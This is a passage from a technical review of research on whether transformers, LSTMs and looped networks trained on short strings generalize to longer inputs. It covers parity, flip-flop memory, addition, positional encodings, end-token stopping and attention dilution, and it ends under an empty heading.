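The Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, while these networks produced output strings. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, therefore trained networks to accept or reject strings. The 18 languages included counterparts of the earlier tasks, and the string lengths were similar, up to 40 in training and 500 in testing. Random strings are often too easy to reject, as the bracket counts showed, so the researchers made about half of the incorrect strings by changing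 a few symbols in correct ones.

Some rankings from the earlier study reversed. On Even Pairs, which amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols match, transformers averaged 99% and simple recurrent networks 60%. In the earlier study, the recurrent networks had been perfect and the transformers slightly behind. Parity remained hard for transformers, which averaged 56%. On 11 of the 18 languages, no run of any architecture reached 100%.

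On binary addition, the best recurrent networks and LSTMs reached 92% and misjudged only strings with the right layout and a wrong sum. A network that checked the layout and ignored the arithmetic would make this same kind of error, and it could score close to 100% if the edited strings were left out.

Butoi and colleagues report both the average and the best run, and the two can differ greatly. Simple recurrent networks averaged 71% on parity, but at least one run was perfect. Many researchers in this field report only the best seed, because they want to know whether an architecture can learn a task at all. If each run has a 10% chance of finding the right solution, at least one of ten runs will find it about 65% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 88% of the time. A high best score is therefore weak evidence about a typical run, while a low best score is more informative because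 it means every run failed.

### Fewer layers than steps

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, asked how transformers solve regular tasks within the training lengths, given that they have so few layers. A finite automaton moves between its states by a rule δ, which gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ)

The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. A recurrent network can follow an automaton directly, using one step per symbol. A six-layer transformer cannot devote a layer to each symbol of a 100-symbol string.

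A network can instead use a computational shortcut. Liu and colleagues define this as a family of networks, one for each length *T*, that reproduce the automaton's states exactly with a number of layers that grows more slowly than *T*. Unlike a shortcut in the usual sense, a computational shortcut gives the right answer on every string of the length it was built for.

One such method works for every automaton. It treats each symbol as a function from states to states and combines neighbouring functions in pairs. For parity, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "stay". Take the string 10110100:

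| Round | Combined functions |
|---|---|
| Start | switch, stay, switch, switch, stay, switch, stay, stay |
| 1 | switch, stay, switch, stay |
| 2 | switch, switch |
| 3 | stay |

The result is "stay", so the string has an even number of 1s. Combining the eight steps took three rounds, and combining 100 would take seven. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton this way, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of *T*.

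Many automata need even fewer layers. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton can be broken down into simple components, each feeding into the next. If the automaton is solvable, a technical condition that many common examples meet, it needs only two kinds of component. One is a counter that wraps around, as parity does at two. The other is a memory unit that holds a value until a new one replaces it. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind, so the number of layers depends on the automaton and not on the length of the string. For automata that are not solvable, a fixed number of layers of reasonable width is not enough unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, which complexity theorists generally believe is false.

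Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of answers right on new strings of that length. Training was unstable, and individual runs often did much worse. The networks had far fewer layers than symbols, so the successful ones could not have used one layer for each step of the automaton. Liu and colleagues do not claim that these networks use the exact constructions in their proofs.

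The definition of a computational shortcut allows a different network for each input length. A transformer can therefore implement a solution that is perfect for strings of 100 symbols but does not work for strings of 200.

### Parity by counting

Parity has an especially simple computational shortcut. Attention counts the 1s, and the feed-forward part of the layer converts the count to "even" or "odd". For the string 1101, the count is 3, so the answer is "odd".

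The network converts the total number of 1s to an answer with something like a lookup table, in which 0 is even, 1 is odd, 2 is even and so on, and it has to learn the entries from examples. Random strings of 100 bits contain about fifty 1s, and only about 16 in a million contain more than seventy. The network therefore sees almost no examples for the entries above 70, so training does little to make them correct.

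If a network computes parity this way, the number of 1s should determine where it fails:

| Test strings | Typical number of 1s | In the trained range? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits, half of them 1s | 50 | Yes |
| 100 bits, 90% of them 1s | 90 | No |
| 200 bits, half of them 1s | 100 | No |
| 200 bits, 20% of them 1s | 40 | Yes |

The network should fail on some strings of the training length and succeed on some twice as long, provided nothing else causes errors at 200 bits.

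The table does not extend to larger totals because the right answer changes with every additional 1. The feed-forward part's output would have to rise and fall once for every two additional 1s, but with standard activation functions it can do so only a limited number of times. Beyond that point, it gives the same answer for all larger totals, which is right half the time. Liu and colleagues note that periodic activation functions, such as a sine wave, would avoid this problem. A recurrent network that follows the two-state automaton needs no such table, only the right response to four combinations of state and symbol, and almost every training string contains all four.

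The experiments fit this account. Accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and it depended on how many 1s a string contained. It also fell sharply on longer strings, for parity and for a bracket language. LSTMs kept perfect accuracy in all these tests. Transformers did too when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out the state after each symbol and to attend mainly to recent symbols, which led them to follow the automaton step by step.

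Counting the 1s and then checking whether the total is even is a correct algorithm for parity. The trained network fails because it has learned only part of the table that maps counts to parities. Liu and colleagues conclude that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts", meaning shortcuts in the usual sense. The network's function differs from the intended rule, but its algorithm is an incomplete version of a valid one. Relying on an irrelevant feature of the training strings is a different defect, although both can produce the same score on long inputs.

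Parity has no C-RASP program, but *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) notes that Chiang and Cholak designed transformers in 2022 that decide parity correctly at every length. As strings grow, the probabilities these networks assign to the two answers both approach one half.

### Remembering one bit

The other component in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem is the memory unit, also called a flip-flop. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, tests it alone. A string consists of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instruction `w` writes its bit to memory, `i` marks its bit to be ignored, and `r` must be followed by the bit most recently written. In the string `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0`, the final 0 is correct because the last write was a 0. A two-layer transformer can represent this rule exactly.

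Liu and colleagues trained on strings of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore". In their main tests, they kept the length fixed and changed this percentage. In sparse strings, 98% of the instructions were "ignore", which often left long gaps between a read and the last useful bit. The chance that the 50 instructions before a given read are all "ignore" is about 1 in 70,000 in the training data and more than 1 in 3 in the sparse strings. Dense strings, with 10% "ignore", had many more writes and reads.

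Single-layer LSTMs made no errors in any of 100 runs, after training on a twentieth as many examples as the transformers. The transformers appeared to learn the task perfectly on ordinary strings but made scattered errors on both sparse and dense ones. Long gaps cannot fully explain these errors, since some occurred over short distances in the dense strings. Across 10,625 transformers trained with different sizes and settings, some changes cut the error rate by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably eliminated errors without adding sparse and dense strings to the training data. With those strings added, 6 of 25 runs made no errors.

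Liu and colleagues count any accuracy below 100% on a one-bit memory task as a failure, although for many purposes a network that is right 99.9% of the time has learned the task. Their reason is that a longer computation may use such a memory thousands of times, and a single wrong read can spoil the result.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) connects these results to C-RASP. Neither a counter that wraps around nor a flip-flop has a C-RASP program. Running totals cannot show which write came last, since writing 0 and then 1 gives the same totals as writing 1 and then 0. Liu and colleagues built their fixed-depth solutions from these two components, which the theory does not predict will extend to longer strings. A transformer can represent both at any chosen length, which explains how it can do so well at the training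 length and so badly beyond it.

Yang and colleagues prove that the regular languages with C-RASP programs are those that can be built by combining bracket languages with a fixed maximum depth. They also give an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language belongs to this class. Two languages can look similar even though only one belongs to the class. Transformers generalize to longer strings made from the blocks `ab` and `bbaa`, but not to those made from `ab` and `aabb`. Running totals are enough to track the position within a block in the first language but not in the second.

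Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages, using strings up to length 50. The transformers stayed close to perfect up to length 500 on the languages that have a C-RASP program, and their accuracy collapsed on the others. Whether a language has a C-RASP program predicts length generalization better than the Chomsky hierarchy, which puts all 125 in its lowest class. But the researchers chose each language's network size and learning rate by accuracy on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 sets of starting weights to find five networks that were perfect at the training lengths, and their main results show the best of these. The experiment therefore tests whether training can find a solution that works on longer strings, and gives weaker evidence of how often it does.

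The class includes rule B, on which the transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues had failed, so that failure was not a general limit of transformers. Yang and colleagues used no positional encodings but placed a marker at the start of each string. The marker's share of the average shrinks with every symbol that follows, so a network can tell the fourth opening bracket from the first. Small details of the input can determine whether a network passes, even when the language stays the same.

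### Recurrent networks also fail

Recurrence does not guarantee length generalization, because the step that a recurrent network repeats has to work in every state that a longer string produces. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) tested recurrent networks on languages of infinite strings. They generalized perfectly or almost perfectly on 92.6% of the tasks. On two others, accuracy was perfect on strings somewhat longer than those in training. It dropped to 50% from a length of around 300 in one task and 345 in the other, so a test that stopped at 250 would have missed both failures.

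Adding recurrence to a transformer, by applying the same block of layers repeatedly, also has limited effects. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained these networks to track up to ten swaps among five objects. Accuracy was 91% on 11 to 19 swaps and close to zero on 40 to 80. Adding a standard positional encoding reduced accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps to 18%.

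*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) traces some of these failures to small errors that build up. It concerns affine recurrent networks, a fast modern type that updates its state *h* by multiplying it by a matrix *A* and adding a vector *b*, both of which depend only on the current symbol. In parity, reading a 0 must leave both states unchanged:

*Ah*(even) + *b* = *h*(even)

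*Ah*(odd) + *b* = *h*(odd)

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that *A* must leave the difference between the two states unchanged, so it also preserves any error along the line between them. Suppose that each step adds an error equal to 0.1% of the distance between the states, always in the same direction. After 500 steps the network is halfway from one state to the other, and it soon gives the wrong answer. The network has the right procedure and could represent the task exactly, but it cannot correct these errors. Networks whose update depends on the current state, such as LSTMs, can return a slightly wrong state to the correct one.

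Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose another explanation for failures on long strings. A recurrent network normally starts each training string from the same blank state. If the strings are short, the network encounters only some of the states that long strings produce, and it can perform badly in the others. To test this, they trained existing language models for 500 more steps, starting each text from the state left by a different text. Models previously trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens could then handle sequences of 128,000. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary text, so it does not show that the same remedy works for formal languages.

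### Locating a failure and explaining it

These experiments are useful for finding where a network departs from the intended rule. Its errors depend on the number of 1s in parity, partly on the gap before a read in flip-flops, and on whether the sum matches the layout in addition. A single accuracy figure for each length hides all three patterns, but researchers can recover them because they know the exact rule and can generate strings that vary one feature at a time.

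The cause is harder to establish. Delétang and colleagues suspected positional encodings, because activity in a transformer's first layer looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150. Liu and colleagues (2022) tested that idea by randomly shifting positions during training, so that the network had already encountered every position in the longer strings. Accuracy on those strings improved but remained imperfect, and removing the encodings had a similar effect. Unfamiliar positions were part of the problem, but neither change would have removed the unfamiliar totals. *TRA* (2025) attributes such failures to a conflict in attention between a symbol's identity and its position.

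A more direct test changes only the suspected cause. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) ran such a test on a recurrent network with the affine state update described above. The standard version fitted strings of length 32 but collapsed on longer ones. The same network, retrained on the same data without the added vector *b*, learned the exact automaton up to length 512. It could represent every task in the study with or without *b*, so the deletion changed only which solution training found. In this case, a shortcut caused the collapse. Networks that accumulate errors show a similar collapse even though their procedure is right, and the accuracy curve alone would not distinguish the two cases.

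## Failures caused by position codes, stopping and architecture

A network trained on sums of up to 16 digits faces several new conditions at once in a 32-digit sum. Some digits are at positions that never occurred in training. The answer has to continue beyond the length of the longest training answer. The network also has to attend to the right two digits at each step among twice as many tokens. Any of these conditions could cause wrong answers even if the network has a sound procedure for adding digits. To find the cause, researchers remove one condition and check whether the failure goes away.

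### Positions outside the training range

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of handling position in transformers with about 107 million weights. Absolute encodings give each position its own signal, while relative encodings depend on the distance between two tokens. On ten tasks, including addition, copying and sorting, most networks were almost perfect at the training lengths, which usually ran up to 20. At lengths up to 40, transformers with no positional encoding ranked best on average. They can still determine the order of the tokens because each position receives information only from earlier ones. The relative encoding from the language model T5 ranked second. It treats all distances above a threshold as equal, so longer inputs introduce no untrained distances. Absolute encodings did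 poorly, and so did rotary encodings, which many language models use.

Huang and colleagues point out that this training never used the absolute encodings for later positions. In their own experiments, training used every encoding, and transformers with absolute encodings did better than those without positional encodings. However, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that even transformers without positional encodings failed on one version of copying at twice the training length, so untrained encodings cannot be the only obstacle.

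In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on short strings with the position encodings of long ones. For a string of five symbols, they drew five random positions from 1 to 2,048 and sorted them, producing a sequence such as 12, 340, 911, 1,204 and 1,987. The sorted positions still showed the order of the symbols, but the exact numbers no longer meant anything. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500, using the tasks from the earlier study by Delétang and colleagues. The scores below are the best of 30 runs with relative encodings.

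| Task | Ordinary positions | Randomized positions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 91.9% | 100% | 20% |
| Reversing a string | 58.3% | 95.1% | 50% |
| Duplicating a string | 51.7% | 75.1% | 50% |
| Binary addition | 54.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| Parity | 51.8% | 52.2% | 50% |

Untrained positions seem to matter a great deal for reversal, less for addition and hardly at all for parity. Networks with no positional encoding also scored only 51.9% on parity, which confirms that the failure there has another cause. For addition, the output format may be part of the problem, because these networks produced all the digits of the sum in one pass and could not use the digits already written to work out the next carry.

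The reversal result has two possible explanations. The ordinary networks may have learned to reverse strings and then failed because the encodings were unfamiliar. Or they may have learned something tied to exact position numbers, such as "in a 40-symbol string, fetch the symbol at position 40 first". Such a rule is useless with randomized positions, so networks trained with them have to learn a different one. Because the networks in the two columns come from separate training runs, we cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right.

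### Lining up the digits of a sum

Schoolbook addition starts with the last digits and carries 1 to the next place whenever the two digits and the incoming carry total 10 or more. The first digit of the answer can therefore depend on the last digits of the numbers being added, which makes it difficult for a network to write the answer from left to right. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000. Zhou and colleagues removed this difficulty by having the network write the answer in reverse.

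Reversal does not help the network find which digits to add together. When a plus sign separates two *n*-digit numbers, matching digits are *n* + 1 tokens apart. Training on numbers of up to 16 digits therefore covers distances up to 17, but adding two 32-digit numbers requires a distance of 33. A network that has learned each distance separately has no learned way to match digits 33 tokens apart, even if it adds digits and carries perfectly.

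*Position Coupling* (2024) deals with this by giving digits of the same place value the same position number. In the same year, McLeish and colleagues proposed a related encoding that marks each digit's position within its number. The digit labels that Zhou and colleagues used served a similar purpose.

All these methods do part of the addition for the network by lining up the digits, so it has to learn only digit sums and carries. Success on long sums is good evidence that it learned those, but little evidence about a network with ordinary encodings, which would also have to learn the alignment.

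### Stopping where the training answers stopped

A model that writes its answer one token at a time marks the end with a special token. If no training answer has more than 17 digits, the model can learn to add and also learn that answers are never longer than 17 digits. These conflict when the correct answer has more than 17 digits.

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) separated the two with SCAN, a data set that pairs commands such as "walk left twice" with sequences of actions. They trained networks on answers up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones, up to 48 actions. They then blocked the end token in the trained networks and cut the output at the correct length. They also trained other networks without an end token. The table gives the median of five runs.

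| Longest training answer | Transformer | Same transformer, end token blocked | LSTM | Same LSTM, end token blocked | LSTM trained without end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0% | 53% | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| 36 | 0% | 100% | 47% | 81% | 98% |
| 40 | 0% | 97% | 85% | 95% | 100% |

The transformers, trained on answers of up to 36 actions, got every long command wrong, but with the same weights they produced every action correctly when they were prevented from stopping. They had therefore learned how commands map to actions, despite scoring 0%, but not where long answers end, which the researchers supplied.

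In the row for 22 actions, much of the remaining error comes from unfamiliar command patterns rather than length itself. About 80% of the test commands there follow a pattern like "walk around left thrice", which never appeared in training because it takes at least 24 actions.

In the LSTMs, learning when to stop also affected the rest of the computation. Blocking the end token after training barely helped them at 22 actions, but training without it raised accuracy to 61%. Newman and colleagues found that once the end token became the most likely output, the LSTM's internal state stayed in one region, and the network then repeated itself or wrote irrelevant actions. Blocking the token after training did not prevent this.

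In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) found early stopping on simpler tasks. They trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, swap the two letters, or reverse the string. On strings longer than those in training, the copying and swapping networks usually wrote a correct beginning and then stopped. When they padded all training answers to 70 tokens with filler symbols, the networks switched to filler too soon instead, so the end token itself did not cause the error. Cheng reports the opposite error, in which networks failed to stop.

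A correct beginning is limited evidence that a network can handle longer strings, because a network trained on strings of up to 40 letters can copy the first 40 letters of a longer one using only familiar positions. Reversal has to begin with the last letter, which is at an untrained position, and the reversal networks were wrong from the start, though they also had only one layer and the known solution takes two. Zavoral and colleagues suggest that forcing the copying networks to continue might show that they can handle longer strings, but they did not try it.

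### Attention spread over more items

Attention gives every item a score *s* and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, gives item *i* the weight

e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … + e^*s*ₙ)

Suppose the item that matters scores *m* points higher than each of the other *n* − 1 items. Its weight is then e^*m* / (e^*m* + *n* − 1). With 16 items, a lead of 7.3 points gives it 99% of the weight. If the scores stay the same as items are added, its share shrinks:

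| Number of items | Weight of the right item with a lead of 7.3 | Lead needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 7.3 |
| 128 | 92% | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | 59% | 11.5 |
| 16,384 | 8% | 14.3 |

The network picks out the right item in every row, but when there are 16,384 items, nearly all of what it passes on comes from the other items.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention must eventually spread thin as the input grows in transformers that draw their inputs from a fixed vocabulary. The fixed vocabulary limits the range of possible attention scores, so no item's lead can keep growing with the input. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no item among *n* can receive more than e^δ/*n* of the weight. On a text of about 4,000 tokens, the average difference in the language model Gemma 2B was 5.7,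 which limits any one token to about 7% of the weight. But the largest difference in the bigger Gemma 7B was 32.7, enough to keep attention sharp at any length people use. The theorem therefore does not establish that thin attention caused a particular failure.

In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) trained a network with one attention layer to find the highest-priority item in a set of up to 16 items and report its class. Neither positional encodings nor stopping can cause errors on this task, because the order of the items is irrelevant and the answer is a single label. Accuracy averaged over 100 runs was 99.6% at 16 items, 78.0% at 1,024 and 20.8% at 16,384.

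Li and colleagues trace part of the decline to the output of attention, which is an average over the items. An average over many items varies less from one input to the next than an average over a few, so on longer inputs the next part of the network receives values packed more tightly together than any it trained on. Layer normalization, which rescales these values to a standard spread, raised accuracy at 4,096 items from 44.2% to 49.2%. Sharpening the attention at test time, using a method from Veličković and colleagues, raised it to 54.2% but made no difference on a similar lookup task.

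These partial gains do not show whether the networks had learned the right rule. The parity transformer in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) does implement the right rule, because Chiang and Cholak built it by hand, but it still loses confidence as strings grow. With layer normalization in its exact form, its confidence no longer depends on length. A correct algorithm can thus produce weaker answers on longer strings for purely numerical reasons. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) avoids the problem by replacing softmax with a formula that can give low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero. In one version, an item that scores one point above all the others gets all the weight, however many others there are.

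### Addition beside a longer task

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers on reversed addition with numbers of up to 16 digits, without changing the encodings or the attention formula. Networks trained only on this task failed on longer sums. When the networks also learned to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits, their addition often worked up to about 32 digits too, although they had never trained on sums that long. Results varied considerably from seed to seed.

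Another pair of helper tasks had the same effect. In one, the network added each pair of digits and ignored carries, and in the other, it marked the places that produce a carry. For 57 + 68, the network should output the digits 1 and 5 in the first task and mark both places in the second. Combining the two results gives 125.

As a control, Cai and colleagues replaced the helper tasks with one that used the same format but only required copying the first number. Addition did not improve, even though this task also exposed the network to longer inputs and longer answers. The helper task therefore had to involve related computation, and untrained positions and stopping too early cannot fully explain why these networks failed at long addition.

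The longer helper tasks probably did more than extend the range of an addition rule that the network had already learned from short sums. Digit sums and carries at 32 digits provide everything that 32-digit addition needs except the last step of combining them. Subtraction provides less, but it requires the same alignment of digits and passes borrows along much as addition passes carries. Cai and colleagues also found that transfer was stronger when the two tasks used the same attention heads, which suggests that addition was reusing mechanisms learned for the other task. The experiment shows that short sums are compatible with learning a rule that extends to longer ones, but not that the networks trained on short sums alone had learned it.

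Training on ordinary text may have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues took successive checkpoints from the training of the language model SmolLM-360M and trained each on short sums. The later checkpoints did better on longer sums.

### Repetition built into the network

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a longer problem. Looping alone is not enough for length generalization, as the failures of Jung and colleagues' object-swapping networks showed.

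Wang, Hu and colleagues (*PAR*, 2026) suggest that such networks fail partly because their training doesn't specify how much of the problem each loop should complete. They modified the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B so that its middle eight layers repeat, and trained it to track five objects as pairs of them swapped places. They trained the output after loop *k* to match the arrangement after *k* moves, and rescaled the internal state after every loop to keep its size from drifting. After training on at most 32 moves, the model correctly placed all five objects on 95.5% of sequences with 512 moves. The same base model, trained to write out every arrangement, scored 0.8%.

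Both changes mattered. A version trained on at most 16 moves stayed accurate at 16 times the training length. Without rescaling, accuracy fell about halfway to chance before 2.2 times the training length, and networks trained only on final answers stayed accurate to at most 8 times. Stopping was again a separate problem, because extra loops after the last move soon made a correct answer wrong. Once the model had also learned to signal completion, it did almost as well as when it was given the number of loops.

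Training specified the correct arrangement after each move, so this success shows that a network can learn the intended step and repeat it hundreds of times, but not that the networks that failed had learned the same step. Wang and colleagues also trained a version without intermediate answers, using the model's own predictions on the first *k* moves as the target for loop *k*. After training on at most 16 moves, this version scored 85% at 256 moves, where guessing would score 20%. The designers had still decided that one loop should correspond to one move.

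Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built still more of the algorithm into the network. Their transformer evaluates logical expressions with every bracket written out. In each loop it finds the most deeply nested brackets, works out their contents and puts the results in their place:

`((1 or 0) and (not 0))` → `(1 and 1)` → `1`

The network stops when no brackets remain. The version for logic has 280 adjustable parameters, some of which can take only a few values, such as −1, 0 and 1. Training on expressions nested one or two deep produced an exact solution in 9 of 10 runs. These networks made no errors on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, some more than 7,000 tokens long.

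Ordinary looped transformers that fitted the same shallow expressions scored between 50% and 61% at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%. The training data were equally informative for both designs, so the difference came from the design. A network that has to work outwards from the innermost brackets only has to learn the logic of ten one-step expressions (two with "not", four each with "and" and "or"), all of which appear at depth 1. But this design suits only a narrow range of tasks, and Ito and colleagues note that it does not directly support long addition with carries.

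Even a looped network can answer correctly on long chains without following the intended steps. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained looped transformers on a task that repeatedly multiplies a running value by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. When that fixed number was 50, networks could answer correctly on longer chains even though most of the earlier running values were barely detectable inside the networks. The task can be solved without the early steps because some multipliers discard information about earlier values. Multiplying by 10, for instance, gives the same remainder for any two values that differ by 5, and several such multipliers together remove all effect of the earlier values. With random multipliers, the last 30 operations almost always determine the answer, so a longer chain does not require a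 longer computation.

### Repairs made after training

A change that makes a network succeed on longer inputs may have removed an obstacle to applying a rule the network had already learned, or it may have led training to a different rule. Randomized positions, aligned digits, helper tasks and looped designs all involve new training, so their success is consistent with both explanations. A change made after training can distinguish between the two if it leaves the learned computation unchanged, as blocking the end token in a trained transformer does.

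Liang and colleagues did another transplant on a task in which the network follows a chain of relations, for example from a person to an employer to a city. In one of their designs, the last token of the input holds the current item, and each loop applies the next relation to it. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens. On inputs of 30 tokens, they took the right next step only 5.5% of the time between steps 12 and 19. The researchers then replaced the state at the last token with the state the same network had reached, at the same loop, when it read only the first 20 tokens. Accuracy on the next step rose to 83.6%. The network could still apply the relations, but the longer input had damaged the state they acted on. Because the transplant supplies a good state each time, the result is evidence about single steps, not about whether the network can complete the chain.

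The clearest comparison uses the earlier task of finding the highest-priority item in a set. Softmax divides all the scores by a temperature, and at zero temperature the top-scoring item gets all the weight. Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes dilution without changing what the network has learned. Veličković and colleagues warned that it could lower accuracy, because a trained network sometimes gives the wrong item the top score.

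*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) applied this repair to two kinds of network, both trained on sets of at most 16 items. One kind compares priorities directly, counts how many rivals outrank each item and picks the item that no rival outranks. It was trained with a soft count, to which every rival contributes a little, and with that count it was right on 42% of sets with 4,096 items. When the count was taken at zero temperature, with the same weights, it was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size, in all ten runs. These networks had learned the right comparisons, and the soft count had caused their errors on sets of 4,096 items.

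The other kind was an ordinary softmax network, and at zero temperature it still got only 36.3% of the 4,096-item sets right. Mohsenvand traced the errors to its scores, which rise with priority but also include a small bonus that depends on the item's class. The bonuses differ by 2 to 6 thousandths of the priority range. In a random set of 16 items, neighbouring priorities are about 60 thousandths apart, so the bonuses almost never change the answer. In a set of 4,096, they are about a quarter of a thousandth apart, so the bonuses often decide which item wins. The sizes of the bonuses predicted each network's accuracy on 4,096 items to within half a percentage point. This network had learned a shortcut, and a set of 16 items with two nearly equal priorities at the top could have revealed it.

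A network can face several obstacles at once and each repair removes only one, so a failed repair is not always evidence of a shortcut. Mohsenvand could identify the shortcut because the bonuses were measurable and accounted for the remaining errors.

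## What repeated training runs show

A simpler experiment than the repairs in the previous section changes only the random seed. Researchers train the same design many times on the same data, check that the runs do equally well at the training lengths, and compare them on longer inputs. If the runs give different answers on the longer inputs, the solution each network learned depended on chance as well as on the data and design.

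One network's failure on long inputs cannot show whether training allows several solutions, because long inputs might be hard for every network of its kind. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) draws the same distinction in machine learning generally. Some changes in conditions lower all predictors' scores together, whereas a training problem with several solutions produces predictors that score alike on ordinary tests but differently on unusual ones. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because twenty networks that all fail may have learned the same shortcut.

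### Addition up to 100 digits

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits. (This is a different group from the one that proposed the RASP-L conjecture.) They combined reversed answers, labelled digits and randomized positions with FIRE, a partly learned relative position encoding. Their best network added 100-digit numbers, 2.5 times the longest in training, with more than 98% accuracy. Networks trained on up to 30 digits generalized only to about 45 digits.

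The 98% result came from the best of ten runs. All ten used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely. Each test used 1,000 sums, so chance in which sums were picked explains differences of only a few percentage points. A second experiment combined three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data. Results varied with the order even when the starting weights were the same, although some starting weights did well in almost any order.

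Excluding two runs with accuracy near zero, more than 90% of wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit, and accuracy was no lower on sums with carries than on sums without. These networks seem to follow a correct procedure but occasionally make mistakes. If errors are independent, a drop in accuracy per digit from 99.98% to 99.8% lowers accuracy on 100-digit sums from 98% to 82%. Part of the spread in accuracy between runs may therefore reflect how reliably the networks add rather than which rule they learned, though this does not explain the two runs near zero.

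Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training while accuracy at the training lengths stayed the same. Cai and colleagues saw similar swings in the networks that learned addition alongside a longer task. So a run's result can depend on when training stopped as well as on the seed.

The run that does best on long inputs has not necessarily learned the intended rule. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 LSTMs to replace each symbol in a string with three symbols from that symbol's own set. Training strings had 5 to 10 symbols and no repeats. All 50 runs scored above 99.7% on new strings like these, but on strings of 11 to 15 symbols they scored between 0.15% and 97.6%, with an average of 32%. The run with the best score on long strings had the worst score, 46%, on strings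 of ordinary length with repeated symbols. Across all runs, the correlation between the two scores was −0.71. The intended rule covers both kinds of string, so the networks that did well on long strings had mostly not learned it.

### Two clusters of results

Ten runs can show that results vary, but they are too few to show how the results are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 transformers of each size on addition and 250 of each size on counting from one number to another. They trained the addition networks on numbers of up to 35 digits, with reversed answers and labelled digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained the counting networks on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. They varied network size by changing either the number of layers or the width (the number of attention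 heads in each layer).

The smallest addition networks all failed at 40 digits. Once a network had three layers, or two heads in each of its six layers, its runs split into a high-scoring cluster and a low-scoring one. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which this split appears as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. A smaller network can still master short inputs. On counting, one-layer transformers of every width were nearly perfect at length 30, but all failed at length 60.

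Above the minimum size, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually as networks grew. An exception occurred on counting, where the share of successful runs fell and then recovered as four-layer networks became wider, even though the successful runs kept getting better. On addition, Zhao and colleagues counted any run that scored above 20% as a success. In the largest networks, the cluster of failing runs disappeared on counting but remained on addition.

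The scoring method might have created the clusters. Under exact-match scoring, an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense, so a small difference between networks can become a large difference in score. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure. Among the tokens in each answer that the network should have predicted with certainty, they found the one it gave the lowest probability and recorded its loss, which rises as that probability falls. They then averaged this loss over all answers. The average changes smoothly as a network improves, yet the runs still formed two clusters, clearly on addition and less sharply on counting.

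The addition test is mild because 40 digits is only 14% beyond the training length. Networks in the successful cluster can add numbers slightly longer than those they were trained on, but some might fail at 100 digits.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues compared networks of 25 million and 268 million weights and found no general benefit from size. Runs varied about as much in the larger networks, which did worse with FIRE position encodings. They did better with rotary encodings, which Zhao and colleagues used, so the two studies may still be compatible. Zhou, Alon and colleagues also usually trained only five networks per setting, too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, while for 120 successes in 200 the range is about 53% to 67%.

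### How an average misleads

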